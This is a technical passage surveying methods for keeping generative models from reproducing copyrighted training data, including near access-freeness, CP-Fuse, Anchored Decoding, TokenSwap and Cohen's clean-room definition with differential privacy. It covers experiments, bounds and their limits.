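Vyas and colleagues first tested CP-k on image generation. To the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, they added many copies of two other images, which stood in for protected works. The copies made up about 2% of the data. They put the two planted images in different halves of the data and left the duplicates in, so that all three models would memorize any planted image in their training data. The models were diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step.

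With a threshold of k = 500, CP-k rejected 3.5% of the images, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy. Without the filter, about 70 would have been copies. The log-ratios fell into two separate groups, and the high group consisted of exactly the images that closely matched a planted one. In this simple setting, the filter removed the copies and left the other images unchanged.

The mathematical guarantee was much weaker than the test result. With 3.5% of draws rejected, k is about 500 bits, so the bound allows a copy to be up to about 2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely as under the safe model. k is this large partly because the probability of a finished image in a diffusion model is hard to compute, so the researchers had to compare the probabilities of the whole sequence of steps that led to it.

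They argue that even a bound of 500 bits may be meaningful. The best available models gave CIFAR-10 images an average surprisal of about 7,680 bits, so under that bound an exact copy would have a probability below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. As they acknowledge, this covers only a pixel-for-pixel copy. An image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by at most 3 steps out of 256 levels gives about 2⁸⁶²⁴ variants that look the same. If each variant were as likely as the original, the estimate of their total probability would exceed 1, so this calculation cannot rule out a near-copy. A useful bound would need evidence that the safe model's chance of producing any recognizable version is far below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, which the experiment did not provide.

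Chen, Kairouz and colleagues question whether NAF has a clear advantage over differential privacy when k is this large. A k of 500 bits corresponds to an ε of about 347, far looser than the values used in private training. The comparison is not entirely one-sided, though, because private language models seem to recover quality only slowly as ε rises.

The second experiment used language models with 125 million and 350 million parameters, trained on separate parts of C4, a collection of web text. The researchers applied CP-Δ to each next token, so computing Z requires only a sum over the vocabulary. The entropy in the table is the average surprisal of tokens drawn from the model's own predictions.

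| | 350M parameters | 125M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of each half-data model | 3.2 | 3.87 |
| Loss with the minimum | 3.16 | 3.78 |
| Loss with the geometric mean | 3.13 | 3.7 |
| Average k per token, minimum | 0.228 | 0.508 |
| Average k per token, geometric mean | 0.058 | 0.166 |
| Entropy per token | 3.225 | 3.637 |

The combined models predicted text slightly better than the models they were built from, probably because averaging two models cancels some of their separate errors. The comparison does not include a model trained on both parts of the data, so it does not show that protection came without a loss in prediction quality. It also dates from early 2023, and the models were tiny by 2026 standards.

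Chen, Kairouz and colleagues did make that comparison, using a network with four million parameters trained on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow. The loss on new text was 3.454 for the model trained on all the data, and 3.460 and 3.563 for the two models trained on half each. CP-Δ, which combines those two, had a loss of 3.499, a little worse than the better of them. Doubling the data hardly mattered for this small network, so the result is weak evidence of how much a large model would lose.

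### What per-token averages say about whole passages

The log-ratio of a passage is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) prove in *Anchored Decoding* that guarantees add up the same way. If each token has a limit on divergence, the divergence of the whole response is at most the sum of those limits. When Chen, Kairouz and colleagues estimated k for increasingly long texts from a fine-tuned GPT-2, it rose roughly in proportion to length.

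A passage's surprisal also rises with its length, so the ratio of k to surprisal matters more than k alone. For the 350-million-parameter model with the minimum, k averaged 7% of the entropy. If k were 7% of every passage's surprisal, a 300-bit passage would lose up to 21 bits and have a probability of at most 2⁻²⁷⁹. Vyas and colleagues offer a calculation of this kind as a "crude interpretation". It assumes that k is near its average for every prompt, which they note will not strictly hold.

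The assumption is most likely to fail on memorized passages. Suppose q₁ has memorized a 100-token passage and gives each correct token a probability of 0.999, while q₂ gives each one a probability of 1/8, or 3 bits of surprisal. At each step, the smaller of the two models' probabilities is 1/8 for the correct token, and the smaller probabilities for all other tokens add up to at most 0.001. Dividing by the total, which is at most 0.126, raises the correct token's probability to at least 0.992. The combined model therefore reproduces all 100 tokens with a probability of at least 45%.

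This is consistent with the theorem. Each token in the passage has a k of about 3 bits, so the sum is about 300 bits. That equals the passage's surprisal, so the event bound no longer limits the passage's probability. The average k barely reflects this, because if one token in a thousand belongs to such a passage, it adds only 0.003 bits. Taking the minimum over whole responses would have given the passage a probability of about 2⁻²⁹⁷, assuming the models agreed on all other responses. Taking it token by token leaves only continuations that both models allow, and q₁ gives almost no probability to any except the memorized one. The geometric mean does better here but would still reproduce the passage about once in 3,000 attempts.

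Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) found such copying in practice in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*. They fine-tuned models with seven billion parameters for 50 passes over small datasets, so that each model memorized its own half of the data, then combined the models token by token with the geometric mean. The table gives the length in characters of the longest exact match with the training text, averaged over the worst 5% of outputs. Each cell shows results for both halves.

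| Task | Model trained on that half | Model trained on the other half | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 1,470 and 1,394 | 43 and 45 | 273 and 285 |
| Abstracts of mathematics papers | 1,398 and 1,571 | 42 and 31 | 342 and 163 |
| Short stories | 1,316 and 1,142 | 26 and 23 | 37 and 31 |

On stories, the combination copied almost as little as a model that had never seen the text. On code and abstracts, it still copied passages several times longer than such a model did. The quality of the code and stories did not fall. The test was deliberately extreme, since few developers would train on the same items 50 times. The runs in the table always took the most likely token, but Abad and colleagues reached the same conclusions with random sampling. In a milder test, Chen, Kairouz and colleagues repeated 600 training samples 40 times each and found that token-level CP-Δ moved the outputs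 well away from the originals. The method often reduces copying, but a low average k does not guarantee that it has done so for any particular passage.

Running CP-k on complete responses would catch the passage in the worked example, because its total log-ratio is close to 300 bits. But the threshold is hard to choose. If ordinary text diverges from the safe models by 0.1 bits per token, a 1,000-token response needs a threshold of about 100 bits to pass. That threshold could also let through a verbatim passage of about 33 tokens at 3 bits each. Vyas and colleagues suggest that long outputs may need a definition that applies to shorter stretches, since a hundred borrowed words matter less when scattered over ten pages than when they appear together. Later decoding methods address the problem by keeping a running total of the divergence and adjusting each token's limit accordingly.

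## Combining a risky and a safe model during decoding

Token-by-token CP-Δ can reproduce a memorized passage because it applies the same formula to every token, however closely the response has followed one model so far. Two later methods track this with a running total. Like CP-Δ, CP-Fuse combines two models trained on separate halves of the data, whereas Anchored Decoding keeps a risky model close to a safe one, within a limit the developer sets.

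### CP-Fuse

Abad and colleagues designed CP-Fuse for two models, q₁ and q₂, whose training data share no protected work. At each token, it picks the distribution p that makes the larger of two quantities as small as possible:

KL(p‖qᵢ) + log(p(text so far)/qᵢ(text so far)), for i = 1 and 2

The first term is the divergence at the next token, and the second is the log-ratio accumulated over the response so far. The solution is always a weighted geometric mean of the two predictions, so the program only has to search a small grid of weights.

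If the text so far is much likelier under q₁, the second term is larger for q₂, which pulls the next token towards q₂. Abad and colleagues prove that either the next token makes the two models' total log-probabilities equal on average, or CP-Fuse samples from q₂ alone.

In the previous section's example, token-by-token CP-Δ had at least a 45% chance of reproducing a 100-token passage that only q₁ had memorized. If the two models split the remaining probability among the other tokens in the same proportions, CP-Fuse gives the passage's first three tokens probabilities of 77%, 53% and 30%. It then follows q₂ for the rest, so the whole passage has a probability of about 2⁻²⁹⁴.

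The tests on heavily overfitted models showed a similar improvement. Among the worst 5% of outputs, the longest exact match averaged about 70 characters for code and 50 for abstracts, compared with up to 285 and 342 for CP-Δ. The code passed about as many tests as before, and the stories were equally fluent.

CP-Fuse has no fixed budget, so its proof gives no number for developers to quote. Its protection also depends heavily on keeping the two halves of the training data separate. Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi (2025), in *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLMs*, fine-tuned models for 50 passes over a set of 2,000 stories. With separate halves, CP-Fuse reproduced none of the stories exactly. When the two models shared 500 stories, it reproduced 49%, compared with 83% for an unprotected model. Only a quarter of the stories were shared, so CP-Fuse seems to have copied some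 of the others too. Large web datasets overlap a lot, so few existing pairs of models would meet the condition of separate training data.

### How Anchored Decoding picks a token

Anchored Decoding, which He and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, does not need separate halves. It uses a safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, and a more capable risky model trained on anything. Write q for the safe model's prediction of the next token and r for the risky model's. The method chooses the p that solves

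minimize KL(p‖r), subject to KL(p‖q) ≤ kₜ

where kₜ is the budget for token t, in nats. In other words, it stays as close to the risky model as the budget allows.

A standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price λ on each nat of divergence from the safe model and minimize KL(p‖r) + λ·KL(p‖q). Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 + λ)·log p = log r + λ·log q + a constant, which means that

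p ∝ q^w · r^(1−w), with w = λ/(1 + λ)

This is again a weighted geometric mean. If r is already within the budget, w is 0 and the program uses the risky model unchanged. If the budget is zero, it uses the safe model. Otherwise, it searches for the single weight at which the divergence equals kₜ.

For example, suppose the risky model has memorized a sentence and gives its next word a probability of 99.9%, while the safe model gives it 5%, a surprisal of 3 nats. With a budget of 1 nat, the combined model gives the word a probability of about 55%. With a budget of 3 nats, the risky model's prediction fits within the limit and is used unchanged.

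### Sharing a budget across a response

Per-token limits add up because the KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the per-token divergences, averaged over responses. If the limits total at most K, the system is therefore near access-free with respect to the safe model, with K in place of k.

The simplest schedule gives each of T tokens the same budget, k = K/T. But the two models agree on many tokens, which wastes most of their allowance, and then disagree sharply on a name or a turn of phrase. Anchored Decoding therefore banks what it does not spend:

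kₜ = max(0, (t + 1)·k − divergence spent so far − prefix debt)

Counting starts at t = 0. If k = 1, there is no debt, and the first ten tokens use 0.1 nats each, the eleventh has a budget of 10 nats.

The prefix debt makes the method more cautious when the prompt looks memorized. The program computes the log-ratio between the risky and safe models for each token of the prompt and averages the five largest positive values. If the average is 4 nats and k is 1, the first four tokens of the response come from the safe model alone. The debt only reduces the budget, so the guarantee still holds. But at a looser setting such as k = 5, the same debt reduces the first token's budget to 1 nat, and no token has to come from the safe model alone.

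He and colleagues chose this design after comparing Llama 3.1 70B with their safe model on 180 excerpts from novels, 180 recent amateur stories and 180 requests for biographies. The two models diverged most on the novels, especially at the tokens with the most extreme divergence. Copying tended to begin near the start of a response. The balance between copying and quality was worse when they removed the debt, gave every token a fixed budget, or let the risky model run until it had used up K.

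### Results on novels and biographies

The main experiments used six pairs of models. The risky models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout. The safe ones were Comma 7B and TinyComma 1.8B, which the researchers trained themselves. Only TinyComma and Llama 3.1 divide text into the same tokens. For the other five pairs, the program converts both models' predictions into probabilities for the next byte before combining them, with a budget per byte.

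To measure copying, the researchers gave the models passages from 16 copyrighted novels and compared up to 200 tokens of output with the real continuation. They used six measures:

- the share of responses with heavy overlap in individual words
- the share with heavy overlap in words in the same order
- the longest shared run, in words
- the longest shared run, in characters
- the total length of shared runs of at least six words
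- the similarity of three-word sequences

For each measure, they calculated how much of the gap between the risky and safe models a method closed, then averaged the six results. They called a reduction of at least 75% "high protection". Factuality is the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported, and fluency is a language model's 1-to-5 rating of the novel continuations.

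The table covers TinyComma 1.8B with Llama 3.1 70B. For methods with adjustable settings, it shows the best-quality setting that reached the 75% threshold. "Heavy overlap" is the first of the six measures, and time is relative to the risky model.

| Method | Factuality | Fluency | Heavy overlap | Decoding time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky model alone | 0.52 | 4.04 | 27.3% | 1.0 |
| System prompt (missed the threshold) | 0.52 | 3.97 | 21.3% | 1.0 |
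| MemFree | 0.37 | 3.18 | 2.6% | 1.0 |
| Reversed context-aware decoding | 0.37 | 3.38 | 2.9% | 2.0 |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.21 | 0.6% | 1.3 |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.77 | 1.1% | 1.3 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 | 5.6% | 1.1 |
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.02 | 0.0% | not given |

Anchored Decoding was about as factual and fluent as the risky model, even though the safe model alone did poorly on both tasks. It also had the best quality at the threshold in the other five pairs. The four pairs with Qwen or Llama 4 were somewhat easier tests, because those models copied far less than Llama 3.1 to begin with. Working in bytes was slower. In the one pair timed both ways, decoding took 1.5 times as long as with the risky model alone, and the first byte appeared after about 3.6 seconds instead of 0.14.

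The table's comparison is unfair to TokenSwap, which copied much less than the 75% threshold required. A fairer comparison uses a stricter Anchored Decoding setting of 2 nats per token, which lowered heavy overlap to 0.8%, with factuality of 0.52 and fluency of 3.93. Anchored Decoding still did better than TokenSwap on all three measures.

### The other methods and what they prove

Using a system prompt to prohibit copyrighted output provides no formal guarantee against copying. It barely reduced copying here, and with Qwen 2.5 72B, copying rose slightly.

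*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Choquette and colleagues, 2022) introduced MemFree, which refuses any token that would complete a run of n tokens from a blocklist. It can store the blocklist in a Bloom filter, a compact structure for checking whether a string belongs to a set. MemFree rules out exact runs of n listed tokens, but not near-copies. Abad and colleagues found that it often avoided a match just by adding a space or a spelling mistake. In code, it sometimes changed a variable's name and broke the program. It solved 32% of one set of programming problems, compared with about 43% for the unprotected models.

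Reversed context-aware decoding also needs a copy of the text to avoid. It runs the risky model with and without that text, then lowers the probability of tokens that the text makes more likely. It has no formal guarantee against copying either. He et al. gave this method and MemFree only the passages that a search tool retrieved for the prompts, so a more complete blocklist might have blocked more copying.

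TokenSwap changes only common words such as "the", "of" and "would". For 110 of these, it replaces the large model's probabilities with those from a very small model, rescaled to the same total. The small model has memorized little, so it is likely to pick a different common word somewhere in a long passage. Prashant and colleagues prove that the chance of extracting a passage of L tokens is at most

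e^(−γ(1−β)L)

where γ is the share of tokens that are on the list, about 23% in web text, and β measures how strongly the likeliest listed word dominates the others. The proof treats each listed word as an independent chance to break the passage, and uses averages over typical text. It does not limit copying of a particular book whose common words happen to be easy to predict, or one that the small model has memorized too.

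In practice, TokenSwap worked well on ordinary pretrained models, cutting exact reproduction from 65% to 6% on 184 passages that Pythia 6.9B had memorized. CP-Fuse, paired with a smaller Pythia model trained on overlapping data, reduced it only to 29%. CP-Fuse was also at a disadvantage because it was designed for two models of similar ability, and He and colleagues paired a strong model with a weak one in their comparison.

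### What a KL budget certifies

Anchored Decoding's scores at the 75% threshold match its results with a very large budget of 5 nats per token, so K was 1,000 nats for a 200-token response. For four of the five byte-level pairs, the scores match budgets of 1 or 2 nats per byte, which are also very large at roughly 4 to 8 nats per token.

To convert a KL budget into a probability of copying, let c be the chance that the combined system copies a passage and s the chance that the safe model does. Sorting all outputs into "copy" and "not a copy" cannot increase the KL divergence, so

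c·ln(c/s) + (1 − c)·ln((1 − c)/(1 − s)) ≤ K

The sum c·ln c + (1 − c)·ln(1 − c) is never below −ln 2, and the remaining term, −(1 − c)·ln(1 − s), is never negative. This leaves c·ln(1/s) − ln 2 ≤ K, or

c ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/s)

Suppose a 200-token passage has a surprisal of 3 nats per token under the safe model, or 600 nats in total. With a budget of 1 nat per token, K is 200 and the bound is about one third. A max-divergence budget of the same size would give a bound of e²⁰⁰⁻⁶⁰⁰, or e⁻⁴⁰⁰. At the 1,000 nats used in the experiment, both bounds exceed 1, so neither provides a guarantee for this passage.

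A bound of one third is close to the best that a KL budget alone can give. A system that recited the passage in a third of its responses and used the safe model otherwise would have a KL divergence of about 199 nats. But Anchored Decoding could not behave like this. The proof by He and colleagues shows that its per-token divergences add up to at most K in every possible response, not just on average. The reciting system would have a divergence of 3 nats on nearly every token of the copied responses, three times what the budget allows.

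This gives a much stronger bound. When every token has the same surprisal, the chance of reproducing the whole passage is highest if the budget is spread evenly. At 1 nat per token, each token then has a probability of at most 55%, as in the earlier example, so the passage has a probability of at most 0.55²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵¹. The table applies both bounds to the same 200-token passage and also shows the measured results for TinyComma and Llama 3.1.

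| Budget per token (nats) | Factuality | Fluency | Heavy overlap | Bound from total KL | Bound using the limit on every response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 3.77 | 0.0% | 0.33 | 10⁻⁵¹ |
| 1.5 | 0.48 | 3.86 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 10⁻³¹ |
| 2 | 0.52 | 3.93 | 0.8% | 0.67 | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 3 | 0.53 | 4.01 | 1.9% | none | none |
| 5 | 0.53 | 4.02 | 5.6% | none | none |

A developer could therefore get a meaningful guarantee and keep most of the quality, but not at the setting He and colleagues highlight. At 1.5 nats per token, the combined system solved 49% of the problems on a programming test, compared with 51% for the risky model and 2% for the safe one. It scored about the same as the risky model on a truthfulness test and slightly lower on summarization.

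The bound stops limiting copying once the budget per token reaches the passage's surprisal per token, and the figure of 3 nats for that surprisal is only an assumption. If the safe model's surprisal were 3 bits per token, or about 2.1 nats, a budget of 2 nats would allow the passage to appear up to 12% of the time. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) studies this threshold and concludes that Anchored Decoding leaks only where its certificate is void. The measurements above fit that conclusion reasonably well, although the heavy overlap at 2 nats suggests that some passages were more predictable than 3 nats per token or that the system copied only parts of them.

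Banking creates another gap, because the strong bound covers a passage that fills the whole response. If k is 1 and the first 100 tokens use none of the budget, the system has saved 100 nats and will gain 50 more over the next 50 tokens. A memorized 50-token passage that requires 150 nats can then be reproduced by the risky model without restriction. A fixed cap of 1 nat per token would limit the probability of any such passage to about 10⁻¹³, wherever it appeared. The gap may matter less in practice than in the worst case, because ordinary text uses some of the budget and copying usually starts early. Limiting how much the system can save would narrow the gap.

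### The max-divergence version

He and colleagues also derived a version that limits max divergence. It sets each token's probability to

p(y) = min{c·r(y), e^(kₜ)·q(y)}

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. No token can become more than e^(kₜ) times as likely as under the safe model. With the same banking rule, the budgets again add up to K, now as a limit on every output. The 200-token passage from the example would have a probability of at most e⁻⁴⁰⁰ at 1 nat per token.

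For a given amount of copying, the max-divergence version was more fluent than the KL version but less factual. It may be less factual because it limits increases in a token's probability more tightly. Suppose the safe model gives the right name in a biography a probability of 0.1% and the risky model is nearly certain of it. With a budget of 1 nat, the max-divergence version can raise the name's probability to only 0.27%, whereas the KL version can raise it to about 22%. Banked budget helps both, but a rare fact needs much more of it under max divergence. He et al. prefer the KL version partly because copyright disputes depend on overall similarity rather than on the probability of a single token. But a max-divergence budget for the whole response directly limits the probability of a long copied passage.

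*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* proposes a simpler alternative, drawing several responses from the safe model and selecting one. With n draws, no response can become more than n times as likely as in a single draw, however long it is. Choosing from 1,000 responses therefore uses at most 10 bits, or 6.9 nats. This guarantee is far stronger than a per-token budget usually gives, but the system can only write what the safe model could have written itself, so it cannot replace a much more capable model.

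### The need for a good safe model

All these guarantees are relative to the safe model. If an openly licensed blog post quotes a novel, the safe model may learn the quotation, and the combined system may then repeat it. The developer has to know what the safe model trained on, which is easier for a small open dataset than for a typical web crawl. TinyComma trained on 169.5 billion tokens from the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and Comma 7B trained on about 2 trillion.

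When the risky model knows a fact that a weak safe model lacks, the two models diverge, just as they do on a memorized sentence, so stating the fact uses up more of the budget. Asked about the South Korean singer IU, TinyComma described a male American singer who belonged to the Black Eyed Peas. With a budget of 0.5 nats per token, the combined system got IU's sex and date of birth right but placed the birth in Los Angeles. With 1 nat per token, it gave Seoul. Across the biographies, accuracy improved with the budget, but more slowly for obscure people than for famous ones.

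A better safe model would match the risky model's predictions more often, so ordinary text and common facts would use less of the budget. It would probably also assign higher probability to the text of protected novels, which would lower the budget at which the certificate fails. The method works best when the safe model is good at general language and facts but has no special ability to predict the protected works. The risky models in these tests are well behind the best systems of late 2026, and a stronger risky model might need a larger budget to keep its advantage over a small safe one.

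### Non-literal copying and images

He and colleagues ran a small test of non-literal copying. They gave the models a sentence from a novel's plot summary, asked for an original story, and counted how often the story used more than three of the novel's characters by name. Anchored Decoding gave the best balance between writing fluently and avoiding copied characters, ahead of system prompts, TokenSwap and CP-Fuse. The researchers turned off the prefix debt for this test because it could make the stories less fluent.

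This is more encouraging than the earlier CopyBench result, in which blocking word-for-word overlap did not reduce non-literal copying. A character's name is a rare word to which the risky model assigns a higher probability than the safe model, so the divergence limit can suppress it. However, counting names is a narrow test, because a story can follow a novel's plot with every name changed. The certificate is also much weaker for non-literal copying, because a safe model may reuse a few characters or events by chance far more often than it would reproduce a page.

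The same approach can protect images that a generator retrieves as references. *CPR* (2024) applies it to diffusion models that use pictures from a private collection to guide a new one. Its two algorithms, CPR-KL and CPR-Choose, both have a proof of near access-freeness and are meant to let the references influence the result without exposing details unique to any of them. CP-k may have to generate and reject many images, whereas each CPR algorithm needs only one run of the denoising process. CPR works with existing generators such as Stable Diffusion, but it protects the retrieved images, not those that the generator memorized during its original training.

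## Repeated queries, informed prompts and the clean-room guarantee

Near access-freeness (NAF) limits each response separately, and with CP-Δ the limit k can change from one prompt to the next. Cohen uses each of these properties to construct a model that satisfies NAF but still lets a user copy its training data. Cohen then proposes a stricter definition that covers everything a user does with a model, and proves that differential privacy (DP) can satisfy it.

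### A prompt that contains only ideas

Copyright does not protect the ideas in a work, so a prompt can describe them without containing any protected expression. For example, anyone may name a dish and describe how to cook it, even though the wording of the recipe belongs to the cookbook's author.

Suppose a training program builds an ordinary model along with a lookup table that stores each training work under a description of its ideas. If a prompt matches one of the descriptions, the model outputs the stored work. Otherwise it answers as usual. A developer trains two such models, q₁ and q₂, on separate halves of the data and combines them with CP-Δ, which takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output. Only q₁ has stored a certain recipe, which has a surprisal of 300 bits under q₂. When a user describes the dish, the probabilities are:

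| Output | q₁ | q₂ | Smaller of the two | After dividing by Z = 2⁻³⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recipe, word for word | 1 | 2⁻³⁰⁰ | 2⁻³⁰⁰ | 1 |
| Everything else | 0 | almost 1 | 0 | 0 |

The combined model outputs the recipe every time. This does not contradict the theorem about CP-Δ, because k for this prompt is 300 bits, the same as the recipe's surprisal, so the event bound only limits the probability of copying to at most 1. If CP-k's starting model also has the recipe in its table, CP-k never returns an answer, because it keeps drawing the recipe and rejecting it.

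The example works only if q₁ has no other possible answer. If q₁ gave the recipe a 99% probability and spread the rest over answers that are also likely under q₂, the combined model would output the recipe with a probability of only about 2⁻²⁹³. Applying CP-Δ token by token is much less safe, since the earlier example needed only a 99.9% probability for each memorized token.

### Many small leaks

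A developer who could prove that one small k holds for every prompt would rule out that failure, but Cohen shows that a user could still recover the whole dataset. A model that ignores its prompt and outputs random bits has no access to any work, so it qualifies as a safe model. With k = 20, the real model may then answer the prompt "1" with the first 20 bits of its training data, the prompt "21" with the next 20, and so on. The safe model would produce any given 20-bit answer with probability 2⁻²⁰, so each answer diverges by exactly the 20 bits allowed, and fifteen answers reveal a 300-bit passage.

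A smaller k slows extraction but doesn't prevent it. For k below 1, the model can answer each prompt with a single bit that is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and the user can repeat the prompt and take the majority answer. By a formula that Saha and colleagues derive for a similar construction, recovering a 300-bit passage with 99% confidence at k = 0.1 takes about 1.2 million queries, and recovering a 300,000-bit novel takes about two billion.

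The answers could be ordinary prose rather than random bits. A hash function can turn any text into a 0 or a 1, so a model could favour answers whose hash matches the next bit of the hidden data.

Asking the same question many times is less dangerous than combining the answers to many different questions. Suppose a user sends one prompt a million times and keeps the best response. If k is 20 and the safe model's chance of producing the passage is 2⁻³⁰⁰, each response copies it with probability at most 2⁻²⁸⁰. By the union bound, the chance that at least one response copies it is at most the sum of the separate chances, or about 2⁻²⁶⁰. But a user may also be able to assemble the passage from fragments in different responses, even if no single response contains all of it. The divergence of the whole conversation can reach k times the number of answers, so at k = 20 the bound for this passage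 stays below one in a million for only 14 answers.

The proofs show that meeting the definition is not enough to rule out copying. However, both models are artificial worst cases that no developer would deliberately train, and the proofs do not show that ordinary training hides data in similar patterns. Cohen accepts that NAF may still give useful protection in many natural settings, but also reviews experiments in which image generators using a variant of CP-k reproduced training images from short prompts with no protected expression.

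### Tainted training

Cohen calls a training algorithm *tainted* if one fixed user procedure can copy from any dataset the algorithm trains on. Given only the ideas of some work in the data, the procedure must produce something substantially similar to a training work more than 99% of the time. The procedure is the same for every dataset, so it cannot contain the works it copies, and the protected text must come from the model.

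A program that ignores its data and always returns the same model is not tainted, provided that two dissimilar works can share the same ideas. The user would get the same hint and the same model for either work, and so could not match each of them more than half the time. A definition of copyright protection should exclude tainted training, but NAF allows it, since both of the NAF constructions above are tainted.

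### Blameless users and clean rooms

No guarantee can cover every user, because anyone can paste in a copyrighted page and ask the model to repeat it. Cohen therefore tries to protect only *blameless* users, meaning those who do not cause the copying themselves.

The test for blamelessness comes from reverse engineering. A company that wants to build a compatible product can give its engineers a specification of what the original does, but no access to the original. If they work in such a "clean room", any similarity is independent creation. For a generative model, the clean room is an imaginary world in which the developer removed one copyrighted work, and everything derived from it, before training. The user behaves the same way there as in the real world.

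The definition has two parts:

- A user is *β-blameless* if, in the clean room for any copyrighted work, the chance that the user's finished piece is substantially similar to that work is at most β. The limit also covers works that left no trace in the original training data.
- Training is *(κ, β)-clean* if every β-blameless user of the real model has a chance of at most κ of copying any copyrighted work.

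The guarantee covers a user who combines answers to any number of prompts and edits the result. It also covers prompts based on a work's ideas. The user may even have read the work, as long as they would avoid copying it when using a model that was not trained on it. Cohen proves that tainted training can never be clean, under a mild assumption about how many ways there are to express an idea. Someone who knows only the ideas would rarely produce the work's wording in the clean room, but would copy it almost every time with a model from tainted training.

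*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) proposes a related test, under which an individual output infringes a work if the system could not have generated it without that work in its training data. Cohen's definition instead compares how likely a user is to copy with and without the work.

### What differential privacy guarantees on a golden dataset

Differential privacy limits how much one training item can change the result, so it can protect a copyrighted work only if removing that work doesn't mean removing many items. Cohen calls a dataset *golden* if at most one item in it derives from any copyrighted work. A golden dataset may contain the cover of *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. It may contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, because that painting is out of copyright.

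Vyas and colleagues used "golden dataset" for a small collection in which everything is licensed or free of copyright. Cohen objects that this is not enough, because a licensed adaptation can still lead a model to copy the unlicensed original. A dataset that is golden today should normally stay golden, since nothing in it can derive from a work that does not exist yet. A court could change that by extending copyright to types of old works that were not previously protected.

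Let N be the number of copyrighted works from which at least one training item derives. If training is (ε, δ)-differentially private and the dataset is golden, a β-blameless user copies with probability at most

κ = (e^ε·N + 1)·β + N·δ

The proof has three steps:

1. For copyrighted works with no trace in the data, there is nothing to remove, so the clean-room model and the real model are the same. The user's total chance of copying any of these works is at most β.
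2. For a work that does have a trace in the data, the clean room removes exactly one item. By differential privacy, the chance of copying that work is at most e^ε times its clean-room value plus δ, or e^ε·β + δ. The post-processing property extends this to anything the user does with the model.
3. By the union bound, the chance of copying any of the N works is at most N·(e^ε·β + δ). Adding the β from the first step gives the result.

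Like the event bound, this bound holds for any definition of substantial similarity, but a broader definition makes it harder for users to be blameless.

The guarantee must treat each whole item as one privacy unit. Under a per-sequence guarantee like *VaultGemma*'s, a novel that appeared only once would still fail the golden condition, because its text would span many privacy units. Works that meet the condition stay protected even if other works in the same dataset fail it.

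### How careful a user would have to be

Cohen works through an example with ε = 5 and N = 200,000. Since e⁵ is about 148, the bound is about 30 million times β, plus N·δ. Ignoring δ, keeping the risk below 0.1 requires a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹, and keeping it below 10⁻⁹ requires about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. The paper gives 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵ instead. Those figures are close to the target risk κ divided by N, which is 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the example seems to leave out the factor of e^ε. With the paper's 10⁻⁶, the theorem would give a bound of about 30, which is too large to guarantee anything.

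A risk of 0.1 is very high for a popular service, because if 100 million people each made one piece, the bound would allow ten million copies. A risk of 10⁻⁹ would allow an expected 0.1 copies, but δ would then have to be below 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. At *VaultGemma*'s published δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, N·δ alone is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, far above 10⁻⁹. Quoting a smaller δ would again mean a larger ε.

Multiplying by all N works is also pessimistic. Cohen points out that a realistic picture of a bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat. A user with a particular subject in mind may need to count only the works that share its ideas. Cohen conjectures that careful users could achieve a β of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. The table shows the guarantee these values would give at ε = 5, again ignoring δ.

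| Works counted (N) | β needed for a risk of 0.1 | β needed for a risk of 10⁻⁹ | Bound if β = 10⁻⁶ | Bound if β = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | none | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.15 | 0.00015 |
| 10 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0015 | 0.0000015 |

If people take as much care as Cohen thinks they can, the theorem is most useful when only a few works are relevant. Somebody would have to decide which works those are, and the theorem provides no method for doing so.

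A much smaller β might be realistic if coincidence were the only danger. Cohen offers a rough calculation based on Claude Shannon's estimate that English text carries 0.6 to 1.3 bits of information per character. At that rate, a passage of 77 to 167 characters holds about 100 bits, which Cohen guesses is around the minimum amount of original expression that copyright protects. If a similar passage had to match half of those bits, the chance of an accidental match would be about 2⁻⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁵. But the calculation does not cover people unknowingly repeating things they have read, which the definition counts against them.

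Nobody can check whether a user is blameless, and Cohen says even the user cannot. To show by experiment, with 95% confidence, that β is below 3.4 × 10⁻⁹, a user would have to make about 900 million pieces without copying once. They would have to make these pieces using clean-room models, each trained with a different copyrighted work left out.

Cohen says the crux of the matter is whether people can avoid such influence, and admits to having no good answer beyond observing that people constantly read copyrighted work and mostly avoid copying it. Cohen writes about using a chatbot to produce something wholly original, "I can't shake the belief that I could do it." That belief is reasonable for everyday writing, but it is not evidence for a failure rate of one in a billion.

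### Who pays when a copy appears

Cohen also proposes a compensation rule that avoids judging the user. If an output infringes a work that appears too often in the training data, the model provider pays. Otherwise, the user pays. Experts for each side can examine the training data and argue about what they find. For a court, this is a far more ordinary dispute than one about what a user would have done with a different model.

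The provider could then choose how much to spend on cleaning its data and how much risk of paying damages to accept. It could also buy data from suppliers who promise that it is golden and agree to pay if it is not. Users would be protected against the provider's mistakes and could control their remaining risk by being careful themselves.

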